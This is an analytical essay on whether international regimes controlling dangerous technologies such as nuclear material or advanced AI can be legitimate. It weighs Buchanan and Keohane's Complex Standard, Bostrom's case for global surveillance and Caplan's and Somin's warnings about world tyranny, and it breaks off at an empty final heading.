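# Legitimacy, surveillance and stagnation in the international control of transformative technology

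## What international control is, and what would make it legitimate

International control of a technology means binding several states to rules that a shared body oversees. Governments have built such arrangements for nuclear material, chemical weapons, narcotic drugs and the gases that thin the ozone layer, and some researchers now want one for advanced artificial intelligence. The usual case for control is that the technology can do grave harm across borders and that no state can prevent this alone. Critics reply that a body strong enough for the job will end up spying on people, preserving the advantage of its founding countries, or stopping research that would have done a lot of good. Part of this dispute is about the historical record, since several of these bodies have operated for decades. The other part is philosophical, since a body can work well without having the right to give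 orders.

### Degrees of control

The lightest form of international control is shared standards, such as the technical rules that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, coordinates so that national telephone and radio networks can work together. Inspection goes further. Officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, visit civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Under licensing, nobody may carry on the activity without a permit. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 obliges governments to license the makers and sellers of drugs such as morphine. A ban forbids the activity altogether, as the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to make, hold or use chemical weapons. The most intrusive form is an international monopoly, in which an international body owns or runs the dangerous activity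 and nobody else may take part. The United States proposed one for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but it never came into being.

The ranking is rough. A ban without inspectors, such as the one on biological weapons, may burden a laboratory less than a licence with regular inspections. Real regimes also mix the forms. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also sends inspectors to ordinary chemical factories, including ones that have never made a weapon.

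### Surveillance, entrenchment and stagnation

The three charges against control are easy to make loosely, because almost any inspection looks like spying to the people inspected, and almost any rule looks like stagnation to someone whose project it stopped. Testing the charges against a real regime requires definitions that an outsider could check.

Every regime needs some verification, which means gathering evidence that the parties are keeping their agreement. Verification becomes surveillance when the monitoring reaches private persons, or when someone uses the results for a purpose other than checking compliance with the rule in question. Mandates and inspection records show whose premises, messages or purchases the monitors looked at, and testimony and leaked files sometimes show where the results went. An inspector who counts fuel rods in a state-owned plant and reports only to his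 agency is doing verification, but if he passes the floor plan to a foreign air force, that is surveillance. The term is meant neutrally here, since monitoring private persons may sometimes be justified.

Entrenchment means that a regime fixes the advantage of some states, firms or officials so that nobody can revise the arrangement or leave it. An unequal rule that members renegotiate every few years may be unfair, but it is not entrenched. Evidence of entrenchment lies first in the regime's text (who may amend it, who holds a veto, whether there is an exit clause) and then in how the regime works in practice, because a right to leave is of little use if leaving would ruin the country.

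Stagnation is the loss of useful research or products because a regime restricts more than it needs to. It is the hardest of the three to observe, since it concerns things that did not happen. Researchers can compare work before and after a rule, in countries inside and outside it, or on a restricted substance and a similar unrestricted one. To show stagnation, a critic must find a clear drop in useful work and also show that a narrower rule would have given the same protection. An end to nerve gas development fails the first test because nothing useful is lost. Stopping a vaccine project that has no safe way to run is a real loss, but it fails the second test because the protection required it.

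### What a right to rule is

A regime that avoided all three would still need to explain to a laboratory director why she should obey it. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane give one prominent answer in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They begin by separating two meanings of "legitimate".

An institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, whether or not anyone believes that it does. Ruling means issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. This right requires that officials be morally justified in what they do, and that the people under the rules have content-independent reasons to comply, which are reasons that hold whatever one thinks of the particular rule. Someone who joined a club and agreed to its rules has such a reason to follow even a silly one.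 Similarly, if the body that regulates the laboratory director is legitimate, she has reason to meet a storage requirement even if she thinks it pointless. If the body is not legitimate, her only reasons to comply are the merits of each rule and the fear of a penalty.

Sociological legitimacy is the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule. It can be measured with opinion surveys and by watching how people and governments behave. Buchanan and Keohane point out in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later article on the use of force, that this belief can be mistaken. People may distrust an institution that deserves their trust because they have heard false stories about its origins or conduct, or trust one that doesn't because it hides damaging facts about itself. Belief still matters, because an institution that people regard as illegitimate is more likely to provoke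 a backlash. Bernstein (2011) deals mainly with sociological legitimacy in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*. He argues that what counts as legitimate emerges from the communities that must accept an institution's authority, together with the wider norms of their society, so an analyst should not assume in advance that the test is democratic. For a dangerous technology, those communities would presumably include scientists and firms as well as foreign ministries.

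Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice, and Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for this. People disagree too much about what global justice requires to jointly recognise and support a fully just institution. Even if they agreed, progress towards justice needs working institutions, so boycotting every imperfect one would hinder that progress. The proper response to a legitimate but flawed institution is therefore to reform it, though one may try to get rid of an institution that is illegitimate.

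### Three tests that Buchanan and Keohane reject

On the traditional view, an international body is legitimate if states created it by the proper legal procedure and consented to it. Buchanan and Keohane object that many of those states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, and so have no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject requiring unanimity to protect weak countries, because it would give every tyranny a veto. They add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful ones inside an institution than outside it.

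Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, thinks they dismiss state consent too quickly. He notes that the principle protects small countries from great powers and that the United Nations would not exist without a commitment to it. He also finds the claim about weak states contentious. For weapons control, consent matters in practice too, even though an autocracy's consent may not give a regime the right to rule. Some of the most important laboratories are in autocracies, and a regime that those governments reject will control little.

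Consent by democratic states looks more promising, and Buchanan and Keohane keep part of it. They deny that it is enough. A small democracy that would suffer serious costs by staying out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hardly joins voluntarily. The chain of delegation from a voter to an international official is so long that the popular will has almost no force at the far end. Democracies also answer to their own citizens, and may happily approve a scheme whose costs fall on foreigners. What survives is a presumption: a body that lacks the continuing consent of democracies which respect rights is probably illegitimate. A few hold-outs do no harm, and the objection of a democracy that is waging an unjust war would not discredit an institution meant to restrain such wars. (By the same reasoning, a ban on a weapon would not lose its standing merely because a democracy that wanted the weapon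 refused to sign.)

Karlsson Schaffer finds this halfway position unstable, because it is unclear why the consent of democracies should be necessary if it is often involuntary and barely connected to voters. A possible answer is that a lack of consent is a warning sign. Scherz reads the criterion this way in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, suggesting that if few or no democracies approve of an institution, something may well be wrong with it.

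The most demanding test of legitimacy is global democracy, which would give every person an equal say in how the institution runs. Buchanan and Keohane reject it mainly because no institution could meet it. No global political structure exists that could give people that say, and a federation of present states would inherit the defects of the undemocratic ones. There is also no worldwide public that regularly debates common affairs. Democracy worth having also needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials, and these do not exist at world scale.

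### The complex standard

Buchanan and Keohane propose a "Complex Standard" in place of these tests. It starts from the presumption just described, the ongoing consent of democratic states, and adds three substantive criteria.

*Minimal moral acceptability* rules out institutions that persist in serious injustice. The authors chiefly mean violations of the least controversial human rights, which they name as physical security, liberty (at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations) and subsistence.

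*Comparative benefit* concerns whether the institution provides goods that people could not otherwise get. It has to do better than no institution. Its standing also suffers if another arrangement would do significantly, not just marginally, better, is morally acceptable, and would not be too hard to switch to.

*Institutional integrity* fails when an institution's conduct departs egregiously from its own procedures or goals. The main example is the Oil-for-Food Programme, through which the United Nations let Iraq, then under sanctions, sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it goods worth $34.5 billion. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle. The political scientist Randall Stone also found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its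 lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. An inspectorate that was lenient with its sponsors' allies would fail in the same way.

The rest of the standard addresses the problem that outsiders usually cannot tell whether an institution meets the substantive criteria, because insiders hold the information. A legitimate institution must therefore produce reliable information about its work, provide it in usable form to those who hold it to account, and open itself to wider challenge. Buchanan and Keohane call this last requirement broad transparency. Officials must publicly justify their important policies. Outsiders such as campaign groups must be able to dispute who judges the institution, by what measure, and even whether its goals are right, and the institution must be able to change in response.

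Openness is also evidence about an institution. If a seller won't let a mechanic inspect a used car, the buyer can reasonably infer that the car is bad. People can arguably infer the same about an institution that persistently withholds what they need to assess it. Openness can also give officials a reason to behave well, because when many outside groups each hold a little information, officials never know which pieces someone will put together next.

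None of the substantive criteria is strictly necessary, but the more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances, if no feasible alternative existed, if life without the institution would be grim enough, and if there were reason to think that it could and would correct the fault. This exception matters little for trade rules, but it could become the whole argument for controlling a technology that might kill millions, because the alternative to control will nearly always look grim. Anyone who accepts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that some future invention may call for global policing could use the exception to defend a very bad institution. The condition about correcting faults keeps the exception from being unlimited.

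The standard covers the three risks unevenly. Entrenchment directly violates the requirement that outsiders can contest and revise an institution's goals. Stagnation counts as a cost under comparative benefit, provided that somebody can estimate it. The standard covers surveillance least well, because privacy is not among the rights listed as least controversial. A regime could therefore monitor private persons closely and still count as minimally acceptable. Misusing the findings would violate the integrity requirement, but extensive surveillance alone might violate no requirement, except perhaps that of democratic consent, if voters disliked it.

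Karlsson Schaffer has a more general complaint, which is that Buchanan and Keohane keep treating disagreement as if it were ignorance. They expect higher moral requirements to emerge as people gain clarity about human rights, and they treat comparative benefit as a fairly straightforward matter. But benefit to whom? He imagines a regime against irregular migration that serves the governments of both rich and poor countries and harms the migrants. More information about the regime would not settle whether it is beneficial, because the parties want different things. The point carries over to technology. A restriction on a drug may please every health ministry that signed it and leave some patients without a treatment, and no amount of transparency will say how to weigh them. I do not think this sinks the standard, but it does mean

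 that any verdict of "net benefit" contains a judgement about whose losses count, and somebody has to defend that judgement in public.

### People whom no democracy represents

If only the consent of democracies counts, most people have no government whose consent counts. Many were already in this position when Buchanan and Keohane wrote. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from a Swedish research centre that classifies the world's governments, puts the share of people living in autocracies at 50 percent in 2005. Democracy Without Borders gives the latest edition's figure as 74 percent, or about six billion people, including those in India, China, Indonesia and Pakistan. Only 7 percent live in liberal democracies, which come closest to the rights-respecting kind that the standard relies on.

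Our World in Data counts 3.9 billion people with democratic rights in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. Whether "the democracies" support an institution can therefore depend heavily on how researchers classify a single country. Karlsson Schaffer had already asked in 2010 whether India and Iceland should count equally, and whether democracy is a yes-or-no quality or a matter of degree, but the standard doesn't answer either question.

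Buchanan and Keohane reply that counting an autocrat's consent would not give his subjects a voice either. In their view, the ban on violating basic rights protects everyone, including these subjects, and outside groups help by gathering information and pressing the interests of people whom governments ignore. The first part of this reply seems right, but the appeal to outside groups is weaker than it looks, because independent groups have the most trouble operating in countries where people lack a vote. Buchanan and Keohane also assign monitoring to civil society and leave sanctions mostly to national legislatures. A person in an autocracy may thus find a campaign group abroad to describe her grievance, but she has no legislature that will act on it. Karlsson Schaffer insists that accountability involves the power to punish as well as the power to demand reasons, and on that view she has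 only the latter.

### When the body can close a laboratory

The other main objection is that the standard is too weak for an institution that uses force. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies like the WTO, and they say in a footnote that global institutions "generally do not wield coercive power". The same footnote describes the stronger kind of legitimacy that philosophers usually ascribe to states, which includes a moral duty on subjects to obey all the rules and justification for using coercion, both to secure compliance and to keep rivals out of the field. Buchanan and Keohane set this conception aside as too strong for their subject. But a body that shuts laboratories needs justification for coercing compliance, and an international monopoly also needs justification for keeping rivals out. An institution could fully meet the Complex Standard without establishing either justification.

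In *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, Held and Maffettone accept that the democratic test of legitimacy fits most global bodies poorly, because political thinkers developed it for communities that claim exclusive authority over a territory and back it with physical force. The test does fit a global body that starts to do both, though the obstacles to global democracy remain as large as before. Held and Maffettone suggest addressing this problem by separating democratic procedures, such as majority voting, from democratic values, such as political equality, public deliberation and accountability. An unelected institution can still give a hearing to the people it affects. Held and Maffettone do not claim that this fully rescues the democratic account.

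Scherz calls Buchanan and Keohane's standard of legitimacy minimal and proposes a graded one, under which an institution must meet more requirements the more power it has. That power depends on four things: the range of issues on which the institution sets rules, how much those issues matter in people's lives, whether its rules apply directly to persons and firms or only through national law, and its actual effects, including those on outsiders. Every institution owes broad transparency and comparative benefit, and each higher level of power adds requirements to those of the level below.

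| Power of the institution | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: narrow technical coordination | Respect them | Consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium: broader or more sensitive rules, applied through states | Promote those relevant to its purpose | A right to contest its rules and actions | A right to take part in deliberation |
| High: rules that apply directly, over many issues or sensitive ones, or with large effects | Protect them, with means of enforcement | Representation through democratic states | Rights for individuals and for states |

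An inspectorate that reports to governments would probably sit at the medium level of this scheme, and a body with its own power to close laboratories would sit at the high level. Sending that body's orders through a national ministry would not necessarily lower its level, because Scherz looks at power in practice and treats a rule as if it applied directly when a state cannot realistically refuse it. This sensibly guards against a common manoeuvre, in which an international body only "recommends" something but every government knows the consequences of refusing.

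Scherz thinks that a high-power institution works best as a voluntary association of democracies, and she leaves open what standards should apply when non-democratic states belong to it. Any serious regime for nuclear weapons or advanced AI would have to include some non-democratic states. So the institutions in dispute are the ones for which her account is most demanding and least complete.

Buchanan and Keohane could answer that their article on intervention already tests their standard on an institution that coerces, the United Nations Security Council, which can authorise war. The Council does badly on several counts. It negotiates in secret, no court reviews its decisions, and the veto of its five permanent members "seems firmly entrenched" without a compelling moral justification. Its behaviour in Bosnia and Rwanda fell well short of its goals. Buchanan and Keohane still judge it legitimate,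 largely because careful studies find that peacekeeping does good on balance and because no earlier body could significantly restrain the use of force.

A critic could take this verdict as proof of the objection. If a body with an entrenched veto and no judicial review meets the standard, then the standard allows entrenchment when other benefits outweigh it. But the paper denies that the Council has unconditional exclusive legitimacy, and argues that other arrangements could legitimately authorise force under some conditions. A monopoly over a technology would need that kind of exclusive legitimacy.

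Buchanan and Keohane had also asked for more than openness when they wrote about force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they argued that states may attack to forestall a future threat only within an institution whose rules make them accountable both before and after the act. A state proposing such an attack would first have to make a contract with a diverse group of other states. An equivalent for laboratories might require officials to put their evidence to a varied panel before ordering a closure, and to face a review afterwards, with compensation if the danger turned out to be imaginary. That would partly meet the objection, though nobody in this exchange designed it for scientists or firms.

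Secrecy is the first of two features of dangerous technology that make the test harder still. Buchanan and Keohane favour a strong presumption of openness because they think better public discussion can correct the ills of too much transparency, but discussion can't undo the publication of a bomb design. A control body will therefore have good reasons to withhold some things. Outsiders then can't treat secrecy as a sign of corruption, as they could with the used car, because an honest body would withhold information too. They would need some substitute for openness, such as inspectors from rival states who are allowed to see the withheld information.

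The other feature is that success is hard to observe. Even for the Security Council, the authors call comparative benefit probably the hardest criterion to assess, because it depends on what would have happened without the institution, and they could at least draw on studies of peacekeeping. When a body exists to prevent a catastrophe that has never occurred, each quiet year can be cited as evidence that the body worked or that nobody needed it. The losses, by contrast, are visible in every laboratory it closes. So the evidence will be thinnest on the criterion that matters most to a claim to rule, which is a reason to look hard at what control bodies have done where a record exists.

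### Four questions for any regime

The definitions and the standard together yield four questions that an observer can put to any such regime, past or proposed.

1. What was watched? The answer should cover whose activities the monitors could see and who received the results. It separates verification from surveillance.
2. Who agreed? Governments may have signed freely or because refusal cost too much, and some of them will have had no mandate from their own people.
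3. Who could change or stop the regime? A veto, an amendment rule or an exit clause matters here, and so does whether anyone ever managed to use it.
4. What useful work was lost? A fair answer names the research or product, shows that the regime caused the loss, and considers whether a narrower rule would have protected people equally well.

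## Bostrom's case for global policing and Caplan's warning of tyranny

Buchanan and Keohane's standard allows for a flawed institution if life without it would be grim enough. The best-known argument that it could be is Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which suggests that some future invention may be so destructive that civilization could survive it only with close policing of individuals, strong global governance, or both. In 2008, the economist Bryan Caplan had warned that a world government created to prevent catastrophes could turn out to be a worse one. Neither can point to an actual case, since nobody has made such an invention and no world government has ever existed, so their premises are easier to check than their conclusions.

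### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy, and adds that nobody can uninvent a technology.

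Bostrom's main illustration imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined case, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and explaining would have spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but some of the banned physicists would work out the reason. It could seize glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Before long somebody would destroy a city, perhaps out of ideology, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

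Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

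The default condition has three features. First, states can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. Second, states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

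Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Humanity's survival of its inventions so far is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because if somebody had drawn a black ball earlier, there might be nobody left to discuss it. But the phrase "at some point" gives no date. The hypothesis could be true and make no difference for three hundred years, and a government deciding what to build now would need to know in which century to expect the danger.

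### Which dangers need police and which need treaties

Bostrom gives four ways out of the default condition and finds two of them of limited use. One of these two is to stop technological development. A complete stop would require inventive activity to end almost everywhere, and he counts the resulting stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favour slowing especially dangerous lines of work, such as laser enrichment of uranium, while speeding up protective ones.

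Another approach is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. The reduction is small because we don't know how many destroyers it would take, which might be anywhere from one to thousands depending on the weapon. If every power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of willing people covers only about 0.3 of a power of ten (the logarithm of 2). That is 10 percent of the risk if the uncertainty spans three powers of ten, and 5 percent if it spans six.

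That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Which of them would help depends on the kind of danger.

| Danger | Bostrom's example | Policing of individuals | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Essential | Needed if any state refuses to police |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack can wipe out | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
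| Many people each do slight harm that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Mostly unnecessary, since polluters can be held to account afterwards | Needed if states leave the effort to others |
| An apparently safe technology causes an accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little help | Helps only by holding back less careful parties |

The surprise attack shows why domestic surveillance isn't a general remedy. During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to retaliate after a first strike, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed, and each would have had reason to fear waiting. Knowing everything that happened inside their own borders would not have helped. Bostrom notes that states good at taxing and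 conscripting people have fought the bloodiest wars. He also suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could have the same structure, because a developer that delays for safety may lose its lead to a less careful one. As long as only a few developers can build such systems, this danger calls for agreement among governments and firms and gives no obvious reason to watch everybody else.

A pandemic agent that was easy to make would require both preventive policing and global governance. If one release could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to leave its citizens unmonitored. Bostrom considers a well-governed state that refuses because its constitution protects privacy, and calls it a "delinquent member of the international community". His argument conflicts with the test of democratic consent, because a refusal that would count against the institution under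 that test is part of the danger in his scenario.

### A camera around every neck

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everybody wears a device around the neck, given the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", with cameras and microphones facing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" decides what to do. The officer may ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an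 investigation, and both software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.

Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that would cost $1.12 trillion a year, which is under 1 percent only if world GDP is above $112 trillion. The world economy reached roughly that size in the mid-2020s at market exchange rates, so the arithmetic is about right. But Bostrom assumes the $140 figure rather than calculating it from the cost of tags, data centres and officers' wages.

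He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so cut spending on police, courts and prisons. These savings also make the scheme more worrying, because they depend on the authorities using a system justified by the threat of mass destruction against ordinary crimes such as burglary.

### Eight million false alarms

Bostrom doesn't estimate how often the Panopticon would accuse the wrong person, but false accusations could far outnumber correct ones. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, there would be 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people. If the software flagged all of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of everyone else (rates invented for illustration), it would flag about 8 million innocent people, and only about one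 flag in a thousand would point to a real plotter.

Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. The ratio in the illustration is a thousand to one, and lowering it to a hundred to one would require a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. The illustration also understates the problem by assuming that each person is tested only once. If continuous monitoring wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of people a day, officers would face 8 million false alarms daily.

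A flag need not lead to prison, because an officer looks at the feed first. If officers wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the 8 million, 80,000 innocent people would still be under suspicion, or ten for each plotter. But this calculation assumes that officers and software make unrelated mistakes. If the software flags a chemist for working late with unusual equipment, an officer may well confirm the flag for the same reason.

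Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces the number of innocent suspects but lets more plotters go undetected. If the system missed 1 percent of the 8,000 plotters, 80 would get through. If each had a weapon that destroys one city, they could destroy 80 cities, which is terrible but far better than 8,000 attacks. If the weapon were a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, one missed plotter could cause all of those deaths. The system would therefore have to be close to perfect against the weapons that most justify building it.

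Bostrom mentions a cheaper version in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This version would produce far fewer false alarms, but somebody would first have to decide who belongs on the list, and the same problem would arise in making that decision.

### What Bostrom claims and what he concedes

Bostrom concludes that the chance that the hypothesis is true gives people a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the chance. This is narrower than a recommendation, though it is easy to read all this as one. He offers no verdict on the overall balance, and says that he leaves out most of the arguments on the other side because people already know them. A hurried reader will remember the blunter summary at the head of the paper, which states that to cope with such inventions in general, civilization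 "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The two statements are compatible, since such surveillance could be necessary for that purpose and still not be worth having.

Bostrom makes considerable concessions to the charges of surveillance and entrenchment. He accepts that stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a dominant ideology or an intolerant majority could impose itself on every part of life. People who believed that everything they said was on the record might become bland and guarded. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, the rulers might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. Bostrom adds that some people might see such a distant institution as less legitimate.

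Bostrom's hypothesis supports a capacity to solve the gravest problems, though not necessarily by fully legitimate means. It is compatible with one superpower becoming so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everybody else in an emergency. Because the hypothesis is about what might keep civilization alive, it gives the laboratory director from the previous section no reason to think that the people closing her laboratory have a right to do it.

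The most troubling step in Bostrom's argument is his case for building something like the Panopticon before any particular danger is in sight. He argues that the warning could be as short as hours or days, while the system would take many years to build. Governments might therefore build it in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a worse one begun in a panic. That could happen, but the same reasoning would justify building almost any instrument of control early, and the people who build it do not choose who will run it in thirty years.

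Bostrom's proposed safeguard is "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and decision-makers would receive only the information they legitimately needed, with names and other details removed where possible. (Some proposals for checking AI developers without exposing their secrets rest on a similar idea.) Bostrom thinks that, with clever cryptography, there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that works well and somewhat resists misuse, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice. Each extra party with a veto makes abuse harder but also slows the response to a threat that may leave only hours to act.

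In practice, Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, which are much less alarming. A few closely monitored companies could supply DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. Sellers of biological equipment could check their customers, and certain laboratories could screen their staff. Such measures work where a dangerous activity has a bottleneck, such as the need for enriched uranium or plutonium to make nuclear weapons. Bostrom warns that a future black ball may have no such bottleneck.

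### Caplan on how tyrannies end

Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, treats lasting tyranny as a global catastrophic risk. In extracts from a draft of the chapter, which he posted on Econlib (2005), he begins by noting that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy. Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was just good luck.

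Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes fail at succession. The founders are ruthless, but the next generation of leaders has to keep believing, and it can see that freer countries are doing better. A regime could shut its future leaders off from the outside world, but it would then risk falling dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind, no freer countries to envy and no foreign armies to fear. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he has in mind better surveillance, methods of controlling behaviour, and longer lives for dictators.

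Caplan sees fascism and communism as movements that believed only great sacrifices could save the world from a grave danger. He thinks exaggerated fears of doomsday could likewise become the rationale for world government. In a passage that he quotes on Econlib, he argues that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since few problems proved as intolerable as they had seemed. Countries that did nothing in particular about poverty often grew rich, while some that waged total war on it starved. This is a good lesson for ordinary problems, but it doesn't carry over easily to a black ball. A black ball is by definition a case where doing nothing ends in disaster, and history can't contain many examples of that kind.

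North Korea fits the premise about succession poorly. In a 2010 post, Caplan attributes the Soviet collapse to the weakness of Gorbachev's generation and names Kim Jong Il as a tyrant still in power (Econlib, 2010). Kim died the following year and his son took over, the family's second transfer of power. The regime has survived next to South Korea, which is richer and freer and shares its language. So a regime can survive both succession and comparison with a better neighbour if it is brutal enough and willing to stay poor. This weakens the claim that rivals reliably bring such regimes down. It also makes totalitarianism look more durable than Caplan's three main cases suggest, which should worry anyone planning to give a government new tools of control.

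Tyrants also face threats other than rivals. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists resistance along with war and failed succession. A world government would still face rebels, rival factions and bad harvests, though a Panopticon would help it against the rebels.

Caplan's next premise, that world government removes the rivals, is true almost by definition of a full world state but much less true of a body that regulates one technology. Members of an inspectorate for pathogens would keep their own armies, newspapers and borders, and their citizens could still compare one country with another. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime seeking permanence would need to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance and social change, none of which a narrow technical body would be close to doing.

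A milder version of the danger could arise without a world government. Caplan's argument applies equally if every government is totalitarian, because nobody would have a free country to compare with their own. Bostrom's pandemic scenario requires every state, autocracies included, to monitor its citizens closely. An international rule that obliged governments to build surveillance systems would give autocrats the equipment and an excuse for using it. This seems a more realistic worry than a single world dictator, and keeping states sovereign does nothing to prevent it.

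Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, though he admits this involves guesswork. If the risk were the same in every century, it would be about half a percent per century. 80,000 Hours considers the risk much lower, but partly because it takes him to mean truly perpetual rule, when his estimate covers any that lasts at least a thousand years.

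Whether to create a particular control body depends on how much it would raise the chance of lasting tyranny, how much it would lower the chance of catastrophe, and how bad each would be. The 5 percent estimate doesn't show how much a body would change the chance of tyranny, because it combines futures that have a world government with futures that don't. If a body raised the chance of tyranny by one percentage point and lowered the chance of catastrophe by two, it would be worth having on these grounds unless the tyranny were more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. Neither Caplan nor Bostrom offers such figures, and reliable ones would be hard to find. 80,000 Hours thinks that some increase in global cooperation is probably worth the risk, but is unsure how to make the tradeoff.

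Although Caplan warns of tyranny, he says in the post that quotes the 5 percent figure that he has never lost a night's sleep over the prospect, and that nuclear war is the only threat in the volume that gives him pause. Nuclear war is also one of the dangers for which Bostrom thinks global governance is essential.

### No way out

The legal scholar Ilya Somin objects to world government because nobody could leave it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he says that he dislikes nationalism and supports free trade and nearly open borders. He considers "voting with your feet", or moving to live under a different government, in important ways better than voting at the polls. Most voters have little reason to inform themselves because one ballot almost never decides an election, whereas a person who emigrates chooses her government and has every reason to learn about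 it first. States that compete for workers and investment also have to limit their taxes and regulations, and they can copy each other's successes. A world state would end this choice, competition and copying, and its voters would have to judge policy for countries about which they knew almost nothing.

Somin also argues that a small yearly risk of dictatorship adds up over time. He supposes that a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in any given year, and puts the risk over a century at 37 percent. That figure is actually the chance that democracy survives (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times). The risk is about 63 percent, which strengthens his argument. The 1 percent is only an example, however, and he guesses that the chance of outright totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is far below 50 percent.

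He extends the warning to strong global institutions that stop short of a state, because they come closer to being one in practice as they grow more powerful and centralized. A biologist whose government forbids her project can at present move to a country that allows it. A worldwide ban is meant to remove that option, since otherwise the dangerous work would move with her. This is useful if the danger is real, but if the regulators are mistaken, moving abroad may be the only way for anyone to show it. Much therefore depends on whether a regime provides some substitute for exit, such as an appeal or an expiry date for the ban.

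Somin proposes voluntary agreements among the major powers instead. A handful of governments account for most greenhouse emissions, so they could greatly reduce the total even if small countries did nothing, and he cites the 1987 ozone treaty as a success of voluntary cooperation. Such agreements are well suited to dangers that grow with the total amount of some activity. They fail against a weapon that one person could make anywhere, because even if an agreement covered 95 percent of the world, that person could work in the other 5 percent. They may also fail when each major power has a strong reason to cheat, as with a surprise nuclear attack.

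### Progress as a protection

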